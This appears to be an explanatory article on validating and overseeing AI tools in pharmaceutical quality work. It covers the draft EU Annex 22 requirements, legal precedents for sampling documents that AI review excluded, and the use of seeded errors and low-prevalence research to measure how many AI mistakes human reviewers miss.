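Clause 3.2 calls for subgroups where applicable, and section 5 requires the test data to include all of them, with enough cases in each for adequate statistical confidence. In an invented test, 900 deviations come from the sterile site and 100 from packaging, and 12 of the packaging deviations are high risk. The model rates 95% of the sterile deviations correctly. It misrates all 12 high-risk packaging deviations and rates the other 88 correctly.

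The model's overall accuracy is 94.3%, and its accuracy for packaging is 88%. But it rates none of the 12 high-risk packaging deviations as high, so its sensitivity to them is zero. A company that tested only overall accuracy would probably approve the model. Twelve cases are enough to detect a model that never gives a high rating, but too few to estimate sensitivity precisely, because each miss changes it by about eight percentage points.

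Clause 4.3 ("No decrease") requires the acceptance criteria to be at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. The company therefore has to know how well its staff did the job. If they recognised 90% of high-risk packaging deviations without AI, a model that recognised 80% should fail, however well it performed at the sterile site. Clause 4.2 permits different criteria for different subgroups, so the company could set a separate criterion for these deviations.

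Using old ratings as the correct answers in such a test is risky. If staff had habitually underrated label mix-ups, a model could repeat their mistakes and still get a perfect score. The draft requires companies to verify that the answers in the test data are correct, for instance by having several experts assess them independently.

Section 8, on explainability, might have exposed the error even if the test had contained no packaging records. It requires the system to record which features of the test data contributed to each result, and a person to review those features before approving the test. For an ordinary text classifier, a method such as SHAP could show that the word "sterile" raised the risk score. A reviewer who knew that a packaging site would use the tool could then ask how the model would score reports without that word. SHAP is much less informative about the sentences an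 LLM writes, so an LLM-based tool would need another way to meet this requirement.

### When the model should answer "undecided"

Many classifiers give each possible rating a confidence score, which people often treat as a probability. Section 9 of the draft requires the system to log these scores during testing, where applicable. It also calls for a threshold so that the model gives a rating only when suitable, but leaves the company to choose the value. If the model's confidence is very low, the company should consider having it return "undecided", and a person would then have to grade the incident.

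Suppose the company sets it at 80%, and the model scores two incidents as follows:

| Incident | Low | Medium | High | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle in a sterile filling room, source unknown | 7% | 48% | 45% | Undecided |
| Labels for the wrong strength beside a packaging line | 4% | 91% | 5% | Medium |

The threshold works for the particle, which resembles incidents in the model's training data. It fails for the labels because reports without the word "sterile" were rarely high risk in that data, so the model has high confidence in its classification. A model can have high confidence even about a kind of incident that was absent from its training data.

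One remedy is to compare the model's confidence with its results at each site. When it gives ratings with about 90% confidence, about 90% of them should be correct. Another is to set a separate threshold for the dangerous grade, so that a person grades any incident the model scores at 5% or more for "high". This rule would catch the labels in the example, but it would also send people many harmless incidents, and it would miss the labels if the model scored them at 1%. Drapeau adds that an LLM's probabilities do not measure whether a statement is true.

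### Noticing unfamiliar reports

Clause 10.4 requires companies to monitor whether a model's inputs still fall within its intended use, and to define how they will measure any drift. Such monitoring could have revealed the problem sooner than the ratings did. Suppose 60% of the training reports contained the word "sterile". If the new reports were similar, the chance that ten in a row would lack the word is about 1 in 10,000. Ten packaging reports would have been enough to suggest that the inputs had changed, compared with 36 ratings at a 12% high-risk rate, and nobody would have needed to know the reports' correct grades.

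Unfamiliar input is only a warning, since a model may grade new kinds of reports correctly. Input monitoring also can't detect a model that misjudges familiar reports, so the company still needs to compare ratings by group. The draft does not explicitly require this comparison once a model is in use. Clause 10.3 comes close by requiring regular monitoring of the model's performance, which a company could do site by site.

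The simplest safeguard would have been to assess the change before the first packaging report arrived. Clause 10.1 puts the model, the system around it and the whole process under change control, the GMP procedure for assessing changes in advance. The company must evaluate whether any change calls for a new test, and fully justify a decision not to run one. Extending the tool to a packaging site changes the process in which the model works, so the client's new rule closely matches this clause. Software could enforce the rule by refusing reports from any site not on an approved list.

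### Less testing in return for a better human check

Clauses 3.3 and 10.5 cover human-in-the-loop processes in which the company has reduced its effort to test the model. The company must then state the person's responsibility in the description of the model's intended use, and monitor that person's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process". It must also keep records. Depending on how critical the process is and how thoroughly the company tested the model, this may mean reviewing or testing every output according to a procedure.

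Pharmaceutical Online's column interprets these clauses to mean that a company may test the model less if it documents and monitors the human check. Bhandari considers the work on the human check harder, because most teams have much more practice testing software than showing that people review consistently.

The draft calls the person an "operator", here meaning the quality reviewer who approves the rating. To meet the draft's conditions, the client would have needed a procedure telling reviewers what to open before approving a rating, training in packaging risks, and some evidence that two reviewers would grade the same incident alike. A file of approvals would meet the requirement for records but would not show that reviewers performed consistently. Even perfect consistency would not be enough, since all the reviewers might accept "medium" for every label mix-up.

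The case shows the risk of reducing testing because people will review the output. The client's staff approved every rating, yet the error went unnoticed until the periodic review. A test with a dozen high-risk packaging deviations could have exposed it before launch. A human reviewer, however, may recognise a strange incident that no test set contained. Because testing and review are good at finding different errors, doing more of one does not fully make up for doing less of the other.

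Reduced testing may not save much work. Suppose two experts each grade the same 100 packaging deviations for a test, spending half an hour on each deviation. That takes 100 hours. If the company instead relies on careful review of 200 deviations a month, at 20 minutes each, it spends about 67 hours every month. The test takes less time than two months of review, although the company would have to repeat part of the test after a significant change.

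Full testing might justify a lighter check of each rating, but under the EU guide a competent person should still approve the deviation. FDA's letter to Purolea includes no similar allowance for lighter checks.

### Industry's objections

The consultation ran from July to October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments, according to EMA (2026). The ban on LLMs was one of the main subjects. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reports that many commenters wanted rules based on the risk and controls of each use rather than a categorical ban on any technology.

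The engineering society ISPE (2025) asked regulators to allow critical uses of LLMs and of models that keep learning, if companies evaluate them rigorously and justify them by risk. It argued that measures such as recall (sensitivity) do not apply to generated text, and proposed others, including relevance and coherence. This argument is unconvincing for a deviation classifier, because the rating is still low, medium or high however an LLM words its answer, and the company can count how many high-risk incidents it missed. Coherence is an especially poor substitute because a wrong rating can come with a coherent explanation.

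ISPE's complaint about the word "critical" is more persuasive. The draft sorts every use into critical or non-critical but does not define "direct impact". Two companies could classify the same deviation tool differently, and only one would have to comply with the annex. ISPE suggested a graduated scale and pointed to existing international guidance that sorts models into three levels of impact on product quality. A tool that proposes ratings for a person to approve might fall at the middle level.

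ISPE also considered clause 10.5 too prescriptive and warned that reviewing every output could discourage companies from using machine learning. It preferred automated monitoring that alerts experts when results cross a set threshold, so that they review in detail only when necessary. In Bhandari's case, an automatic alert for a site with no high ratings would have worked better than the approvals did. But somebody would have had to think of monitoring by site, and an alert tied to the company-wide share would probably not have gone off.

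ISPE's comments on two further clauses would make the draft easier to apply. ISPE asked regulators to explain that subgroups matter because a model may perform differently in each. It also noted that an AI may change a process so much that nobody can compare the new performance with the old, which would make "no decrease" impossible to test. A deviation classifier should still be tested for this, because staff and the model can grade the same incidents.

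The European Commission's consultation page lists training data quality among the annex's points of emphasis, but the draft has two sections on test data and none on training data. In Bioprocess Online's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026), the interviewer Jon O'Connell says most comments asked for a section on training data and bias. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's inspectors' group, replied that companies want to know how to show that their data are representative. A requirement to list the sites that supplied the training data would have made the missing packaging site obvious.

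### What the inspectors want to know

At a meeting with industry in February 2026, regulators said they were in "listening mode" and took no position on allowing LLMs. By May, Cuddy was saying that the drafting group had to decide whether the text's focus could move from whether a model is deterministic to how it affects products and patients, and how a company can reduce the risk.

EMA held a workshop on the question on 30 June and 1 July. Its *Good manufacturing practice* page lists what it asked the experts, and many of the questions are about guardrails, which are controls that block or redirect a model's output. EMA asked how reliably guardrails can prevent or detect invented data and wrong recommendations, what should happen when they fail, and how much human oversight companies would still need. It also asked whether that oversight is enough to ensure accuracy, traceability and accountability.

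These worries are reasonable, and the deviation classifier illustrates EMA's concern about uses where defects are hard to detect but could seriously affect patients. A guardrail that checked whether the AI had returned a valid rating would have passed every "medium" from the packaging site, though one that rejected unfamiliar reports might have stopped them.

EMA also asked whether some critical decisions should remain off limits whatever the controls, and whether guardrails could take so much effort that using an LLM would be impractical. An LLM that writes open-ended root-cause analyses would probably be harder to justify than the deviation tool. The company can test the tool's ratings against answers that experts have agreed on, but a root-cause analysis may have many acceptable answers and many ways to leave something out.

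The workshop's first day was public, and the drafting group reviewed the contributions in private on the second. EMA had invited academics and other regulators as well as industry, but its *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigns the presentations on all six topics, including human oversight, to industry association representatives. The associations know the practical difficulties well, but their members also want permission to use the technology. EMA said it expected the workshop to produce a report, which does not appear to be public yet.

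### The timetable

In February, EMA expected to publish the final annex by the end of 2026. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting on 16 June, give early 2027 instead. The compliance-software company SciLife reports that the inspectors aim, under their work plan, to send a final text to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026, which is consistent with that date. Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November, when Bhandari's column appeared.

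The final version could differ considerably, especially on LLMs. EMA's June minutes also record a plan to align the annex with upcoming general guidance on good machine-learning practice, so some requirements could move or change. Companies therefore shouldn't treat the draft's clause numbers or its ban as settled.

A company that plans to introduce a deviation classifier still has good reason to measure its staff's performance now. Once reviewers routinely see the AI's ratings, the company can no longer tell from their decisions how well they would have graded the deviations alone. It could recreate that baseline later by hiding the ratings, but only if its reviewers had stayed practiced enough to grade without them.

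## Measuring what the AI and the reviewer miss

Somebody noticed the packaging site's wrong ratings after sorting a few months of results by site. A company can also look for misses deliberately. It can have an expert read a random sample of the records that the AI passed as clean, to estimate how much the AI misses. It can also plant known errors among the findings its reviewers check and count how many they miss. Lawyers have the most experience with sampling, because opponents in lawsuits have long argued over whether software overlooked documents. Drug plants and airports have long used planted errors to test their inspectors.

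### The samples in the chicken case

In an American lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents the other has properly requested, called responsive documents. A company with millions of files often uses technology-assisted review (TAR), in which software learns from documents lawyers have sorted and then ranks or excludes the rest. The opponent sees what the company hands over but not what the software excluded, much like a compliance reviewer who sees only what the AI flagged.

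A federal court in Illinois set out a way to test such a review in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), a dispute over the price of chicken. Once a company believed that it had found substantially all the responsive documents, it had to draw random samples from three groups:

| Group | Documents in the sample |
|---|---|
| Identified as responsive | 500 |
| Rejected by a human reviewer | 500 |
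| Excluded by the software, so that nobody had read them | 2,000 |

The order required testing of human review as well as software. A company that used only human reviewers had to sample 2,500 of the documents those reviewers had rejected.

The company then mixed the 3,000 documents and removed any sign of which group each came from or how anyone had coded it. A lawyer who knew the case judged every document afresh. According to the order, the company hid the earlier coding to keep this second review blind. An expert who knows that a colleague has rejected a document may be inclined to agree, and one who works for the company also has a reason not to find anything new.

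The order let the company draw its own samples and choose its own expert, but required it to disclose the results to its opponent. The opponent received a table of all 3,000 decisions and a copy of every non-privileged responsive document in the sample that the company had not already identified for production. The opponent could therefore judge how many documents the review had missed and how important they were. If the two sides disagreed about whether the review was complete, a court-appointed expert decided.

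### From six missed issues to a recall of 77%

A drug plant can use the same method. Suppose an AI reads 10,000 records and flags 400, and 320 of the flags turn out to be real issues. An expert then reads a random 600 of the 9,600 unflagged records and finds 6 issues that the AI missed. That is 1% of the sample, so the plant can estimate that the AI missed about 96 issues in all. Recall is the share of all real issues that the AI found:

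recall = 320 ÷ (320 + 96) = 77%

The estimate is rough because it depends on only six records. The 95% confidence interval for the number of missed issues runs from about 35 to about 208, which puts recall between 61% and 90%. If the expert read 2,400 records and found 24 issues, the estimate would still be 77%, but the interval would narrow to about 69% to 84%. At ten minutes a record, the smaller sample takes 100 hours, the larger one takes 400, and reading all 9,600 records would take 1,600.

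Many missed issues can remain even when a sample contains none. If the true rate of missed issues were 1%, the chance of finding none in 300 records would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. A plant that finds none in 300 records can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. (In general, this upper limit is about three divided by the sample size.) But 1% of 9,600 records is 96 missed issues, so the sample doesn't rule out a recall of 77%.

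Checking the flags more carefully cannot raise this figure. If reviewers examined all 400 flags without error, they would reject the 80 false ones and keep the 320 real ones, but the 96 missed issues would still be in records that nobody had opened.

Reviewers can, however, lower it. Suppose they confirm 310 of the real flags and wrongly reject the other 10. The chicken order's formula counts those 10 as misses too, because it covers documents that people rejected as well as those that software excluded:

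recall of the whole process = 310 ÷ (310 + 10 + 96) = 75%

### How courts treat review by an LLM

LLMs have started to make these decisions in place of lawyers. In July 2026 a federal court in California approved a protocol that the two sides had negotiated in *James v. Cerebras*, in which authors accuse a chip maker of training its language models on pirated books. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) reports that a side using AI must disclose every prompt, and any change to a prompt within three business days. That side must also list the kinds of document the AI did not analyse, such as spreadsheets or bad scans, and say how it reviewed those instead. A plant needs the same list, since a batch record with unreadable handwriting should not count as one the AI passed.

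The protocol requires a random sample of the documents the AI excluded, large enough for 95% confidence and a margin of error of two percentage points. That is about 2,400 documents by the usual formula. In *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*, a podcast for litigators, Twigger, who has practised for about 30 years, says a five-point margin, which is common in technology-assisted review (TAR), requires a sample only about a sixth as large. The two sides must also check for hallucination and "oversummarization". Twigger says she would never have agreed to any of these requirements.

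Under the protocol, the sides must confer and take corrective steps if elusion, the share of excluded documents that are responsive, exceeds 3%. They must also report recall, but Twigger mentions no minimum for it. A drug plant should not copy this limit on elusion, because elusion is low whenever issues are rare. In the example above, elusion is 1%. If it were 3%, the AI would have missed 288 issues and its recall would be only 53%. If only 300 of the 10,000 records contained an issue, an AI that flagged nothing would meet the limit. The choice between recall and elusion was already in dispute in 2024, in a case against OpenAI before the same judge, according to Sidley.

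Without an agreement, an opponent may not get any of these figures. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, another California case, an LLM-based tool made the final decision on each document, and people checked samples of its answers. The plaintiffs asked for LinkedIn's elusion estimates and error rate. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) explains that the court refused because the plaintiffs had not identified a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn produced. The error figures might have been their best evidence of one. But the two sides had agreed earlier on what each must disclose, and LinkedIn had disclosed more than that.

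Another court in the same district was less protective at almost the same time. On 2 July it ordered Uber to give the Federal Trade Commission a random sample of documents that reviewers had marked non-responsive while training a TAR system, according to *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026). The agreed protocol in a third case, *EEOC v. Tesla*, calls for "a statistically sound methodology to determine the recall rate", according to TransPerfect Legal's *EEOC v. Tesla, Inc*. Unlike these plaintiffs, a drug plant has both the records and the AI's answers, so it can draw a sample whenever it likes.

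### What a recall figure can hide

*Legalweek’s GenAI mock courtroom may be the warning nobody heeded* (Cameron, 2026) describes a mock hearing at a legal conference where the judge accepted LLM review because of its recall and precision (the share of its positive answers that are right). Cameron thinks relying on those statistics is the problem. The figures are still useful, but they can hide several things.

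A recall figure covers only the records that reached the AI. LinkedIn first narrowed its files with 25 search strings, and any responsive document the searches excluded would not count as an AI miss. The Illinois court's protocol also assumes that the collection was adequate. If the searches kept 80% of the responsive documents and the AI found 77% of those, the whole process would find only 62%. A plant has the same problem if it gives the AI only deviation reports, because a breach that nobody reported as a deviation isn't among the 10,000 records.

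Recall also treats every miss alike. Suppose five of the six issues in the sample are late signatures and the sixth is a sterility test that nobody performed. Recall is still 77%, but the plant would have to investigate the missing test immediately and search every other record for the same omission. The chicken order says an estimate of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, but that the number isn't decisive and the importance of the missed documents also matters.

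Drug plants should set a separate and much higher standard for critical issues rather than use that range as a pass mark. In a lawsuit, ten emails may prove the same point, so missing two may change little. But finding a deviation in one batch does not protect a patient who receives another batch with a deviation that the AI missed.

A single random sample may also contain very few records from a small site. If packaging supplied 100 of the 9,600 unflagged records, a sample of 600 would include about six of them, too few to reveal the kind of failure that Bhandari described. The plant would need to sample that site separately.

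The expert who reads the sample can also miss issues. If the expert finds only three of every four, the sample contained eight issues rather than six, the AI missed about 128 in all, and its recall was 71%. A second expert could test for this by independently reading part of the sample.

When drug plants inspect injectable medicines, they already recheck a sample of the vials that passed, and they also test the inspectors. People or machines inspect every vial for particles, cracks and other defects. ECA Academy's *The Role of Visual Inspection in the Release of Parenterals* explains that an inspection has only some probability of finding a defect, so the US Pharmacopoeia, which sets American standards for medicines, calls for inspecting a sample of the accepted vials again.

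### How plants qualify the people who inspect vials

An inspector typically looks at each vial for about five seconds against a white background and five against a black one. *Visual Inspection of Medicinal Products for Parenteral Use* (Posset, Krumbein and colleagues, 2025), an industry guide, describes how new inspectors qualify. The trainee studies a kit containing every known kind of defect, then works alongside an experienced inspector who rechecks every vial. The qualification test uses a different kit that mixes defective vials with good ones. This kit contains about as many vials as an inspector normally examines between breaks.

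To pass, the trainee must find every critical defect and a set share of the major ones. The trainee may also reject only a limited share of good vials, for instance 5% to 10%. Without this limit, a trainee who rejected every vial would get a perfect score. Inspectors requalify at least every 12 months.

When a machine takover inspection from people, plants compare the two using a method named after Julius Knapp. Qualified inspectors and the machine each examine the same kit at least ten times, and the machine must detect defects at least as well as the people do. They repeat the inspection because the same person may reject a scratched vial one day and pass it the next. An LLM can also give different answers to the same record, so a plant comparing an LLM with its staff should run every test record several times.

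Knapp found that no more than a quarter of the vials in a kit should be defective. Posset and colleagues say that in most kits only about 10% are defective, because people who expect many defects reject too readily. Plants also keep adding new defects from production to the training kits. Where real examples are unavailable or would not last, they use photographs or artificial defects.

The main weakness of such a test is that inspectors know they are being tested. Some regulators want inspectors to qualify while tired, at the end of a shift. Posset and colleagues doubt this would work, because people are nervous when their job may depend on the result, and adrenaline counteracts fatigue. By the same reasoning, a yearly exam would measure inspectors at their most alert, when they may perform better than on an ordinary afternoon.

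Airports get around this by testing screeners during ordinary work, a practice known as threat image projection. Software adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, a message explains that the threat was artificial. Otherwise the software records a miss, which endangers nobody because the threat exists only on the screen. Screeners know about the tests but not when the next one will come.

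### People miss more errors when errors are rare

People miss a larger share of threats when threats are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools in cluttered images, a task somewhat like screening baggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) repeated the experiment with 20 young adults. Half of them could press a key to change their previous answer.

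| Images that contained a tool | Tools missed without the key | Tools missed with the key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Fleck and Mitroff conclude that many people had seen the tool but had pressed "absent" out of habit. They found no significant effect of rarity among those who could correct themselves, though with ten people in each group they could easily have missed a modest one. Chen and Howe (2016), reviewing earlier work in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, report that a correction key also helps less when the search is difficult. Letting reviewers reopen an approval is still an easy precaution, as long as the audit trail keeps both decisions.

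Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that mammography specialists in a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe missed 30% of cancers in the clinical setting but only 12% of the same cancers when cancers were common. The gap was larger in a luggage-screening game that Mitroff and Biggs analysed, where players found 92% of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time (Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*).

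*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, a large shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, so the true figure may be lower. The paper found no consistent loss in people's ability to tell a target from its surroundings. Most of the studies used target rates of 2% to 5%, and few went below 1%.

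A company's reviewers may therefore get worse at catching errors as its AI gets better. Fleck and Mitroff's results without the correction key show the possible scale. If an AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 findings and reviewers miss 19% of them, 19 errors get through. If a new version makes only 20 errors, about four would get through at the same miss rate, but about six would if reviewers now miss 31%. Fewer errors still get through with the better AI, but the drop is smaller than the company would expect from its old figures.

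These percentages come from people looking at pictures for a few seconds, and they may not apply to text. A reviewer who must enter two recorded times from a batch record is less able to answer out of habit. Someone who reads 80 pages to confirm "no deviation", after doing the same for the past 300 batches, is more like the screener.

The same effect could distort the sampling of unflagged records, because an expert who reads 600 records with only 6 issues among them is also looking for something rare. The chicken protocol mixed in 500 documents already identified as responsive, which meant the expert would see responsive ones fairly often, although the order's only stated reason was to keep the review blind. A plant could add 100 records with confirmed flags to its 600 so that the expert sees issues more often.

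### Can planted errors keep reviewers alert?

If rarity makes people less likely to report a problem, planting many extra problems might help. Chen and Howe tested this for breast screening, using simple artificial images and student-age volunteers. In one arrangement, two people examined each image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person examined each image and used the time saved to examine extra images that always contained a target. This raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The volunteers knew about the extra images and received feedback on them.

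People found more of the real targets with the added images, but they also raised more false alarms. There was no convincing evidence that they had become better at telling targets from non-targets, and Chen and Howe decided they could not recommend a clinical trial. The tradeoff may be more attractive for a drug plant, because an unnecessary second look at a batch record only takes some time, while a false alarm in breast screening frightens a healthy woman. But at that rate a plant would be adding about seven invented cases for every ten real ones, which would be too much extra work for most quality units.

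The kind of planted error matters too. In earlier experiments by Wolfe's group, as Chen and Howe describe them, people found a rare tool more often when other tools appeared frequently, but a water bottle that appeared in 44% of the images did not help them find a rare gun. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives a more pessimistic account of the same research, in which only one of seven remedies improved the detection of rare targets. That remedy was short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback. Chen and Howe add that the benefit fades within a few dozen images.

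Feedback can also do harm. Caruso and colleagues found that people shifted further towards answering "nothing here" in studies that told them after every image whether they were right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. A plant should therefore tell reviewers promptly about each planted error they miss, but not tell them each time they correctly pass a clean record.

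Planted errors seem safest when used mainly to measure how well reviewers catch mistakes. Suppose five reviewers each check 100 findings a day, or about 10,000 a month in total. Fifty planted errors a month would be one finding in 200, too few to change what reviewers expect, so the result should reflect their everyday performance. An exam with 50 errors in 100 findings would probably overstate it.

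### Building seeds for text

A good seeded error, or seed, is harder to make for a compliance finding than for an X-ray, because it has to be plausible and the reviewer must be able to find it from the documents. The best source of seeds is the AI's own past errors. If the sample of unflagged records shows that the AI misread a handwritten 14:10 as 17:10, the plant can create the same error for another batch. The sample will also reveal kinds of error nobody had thought of, so the seeds will become more realistic over time.

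The plant should alter the finding and leave the original record alone. To seed the misread hold time, it would show the reviewer the false "no deviation" summary while the batch record kept the true times. The error would exist only on the reviewer's screen, like the airport's artificial gun, so nobody would have put a false entry into a GMP record. To seed a missed issue, the plant can take a record with a confirmed breach and hide the flag.

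A seed could still do damage if it affected a real decision. A reviewer who accepted the summary above would have approved a batch that stood too long. Somebody outside the review team should therefore keep a list of the seeds and the correct findings. As soon as a reviewer decides on a seed, the software should store the answer in a separate test log, show the correct finding and ask for a real decision. It should also block the release of any batch with an open seed. At the end of each day, the number of seeds withdrawn should match the number inserted.

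Reviewers should know that seeds exist. Chen and Howe told their volunteers about them because a hospital could not deceive its radiologists. A plant that secretly tested its staff would probably lose their trust when they found out.

The greater danger is that reviewers learn to recognise the seeds instead of the errors. Seeds might all arrive on Monday, come from old batches, or have a slightly different style because one person wrote them. The plant can test for this by giving a colleague a mixture of seeds and genuine AI errors and asking which are which. If the colleague does better than chance, the seeds need to be more like the genuine errors. It also helps to retire each seed after use, have several people write new ones, and keep some kinds of error out of training so that the test includes errors reviewers have not practised on.

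As a final safeguard, an expert can recheck a random sample of the findings that reviewers approved, without knowing the reviewers' decisions. If reviewers catch 80% of the seeded errors but the recheck suggests that they catch only half of the AI's real errors, the seeded errors are too easy to spot.

### Reading a score of 40 out of 50

If the five reviewers catch 40 of the month's 50 seeds, their detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 66% to 90%. With 200 seeds and the same rate, the interval would be about 74% to 85%. The plant should not use one month's results to rank its reviewers, because each of them saw only about ten seeds, and a reviewer who caught eight of them would have an interval of 44% to 97%.

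The average can also hide a serious weakness, as in this invented breakdown:

| Seeded error | Seeds | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Misread time or number | 20 | 19 |
| Outdated version of a procedure | 10 | 9 |
| Wrong cause | 10 | 7 |
| "Minor" grade without supporting data | 10 | 5 |

The reviewers are good at checking numbers but catch only half of the unsupported grades. Similarly, participants in Beck's experiment did worst on errors that required knowledge of the rules. Ten seeds are too few to be sure, but the plant could test grades more heavily the following month. If the pattern persisted, the plant could hide the AI's grade until the reviewer had chosen one. Records like these would also help the plant meet the draft Annex 22's requirement to monitor reviewers' performance.

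The test needs correct findings as well as wrong ones, for the same reason that vial inspectors face a limit on false rejects. Suppose experts have confirmed that 100 of the month's findings are correct, and the reviewers reject two of them. The plant now has estimates for two of the three unknowns behind the override rate: *c* (wrong findings rejected) is 80%, and *f* (correct findings rejected) is 2%. If the override rate for the AI's ordinary findings is 5%, it can work out *e*, the share of findings that are wrong:

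*e* = (override rate − *f*) ÷ (*c* − *f*) = (5% − 2%) ÷ (80% − 2%) = 3.8%

Reviewers miss a fifth of those errors, so they approve about 8 wrong findings in every 1,000. If *c* is between 66% and 90%, that number is between 3 and 16. The estimate is even more sensitive to *f*. If reviewers reject 4% of correct findings instead of 2%, *e* falls to 1.3%, so the plant needs several hundred confirmed findings before it can rely on the result. The calculation also assumes that the seeds are as hard to catch as the AI's own errors, and it covers only findings that reach a reviewer. Issues in records that nobody opens will appear only in the sample of unflagged records.
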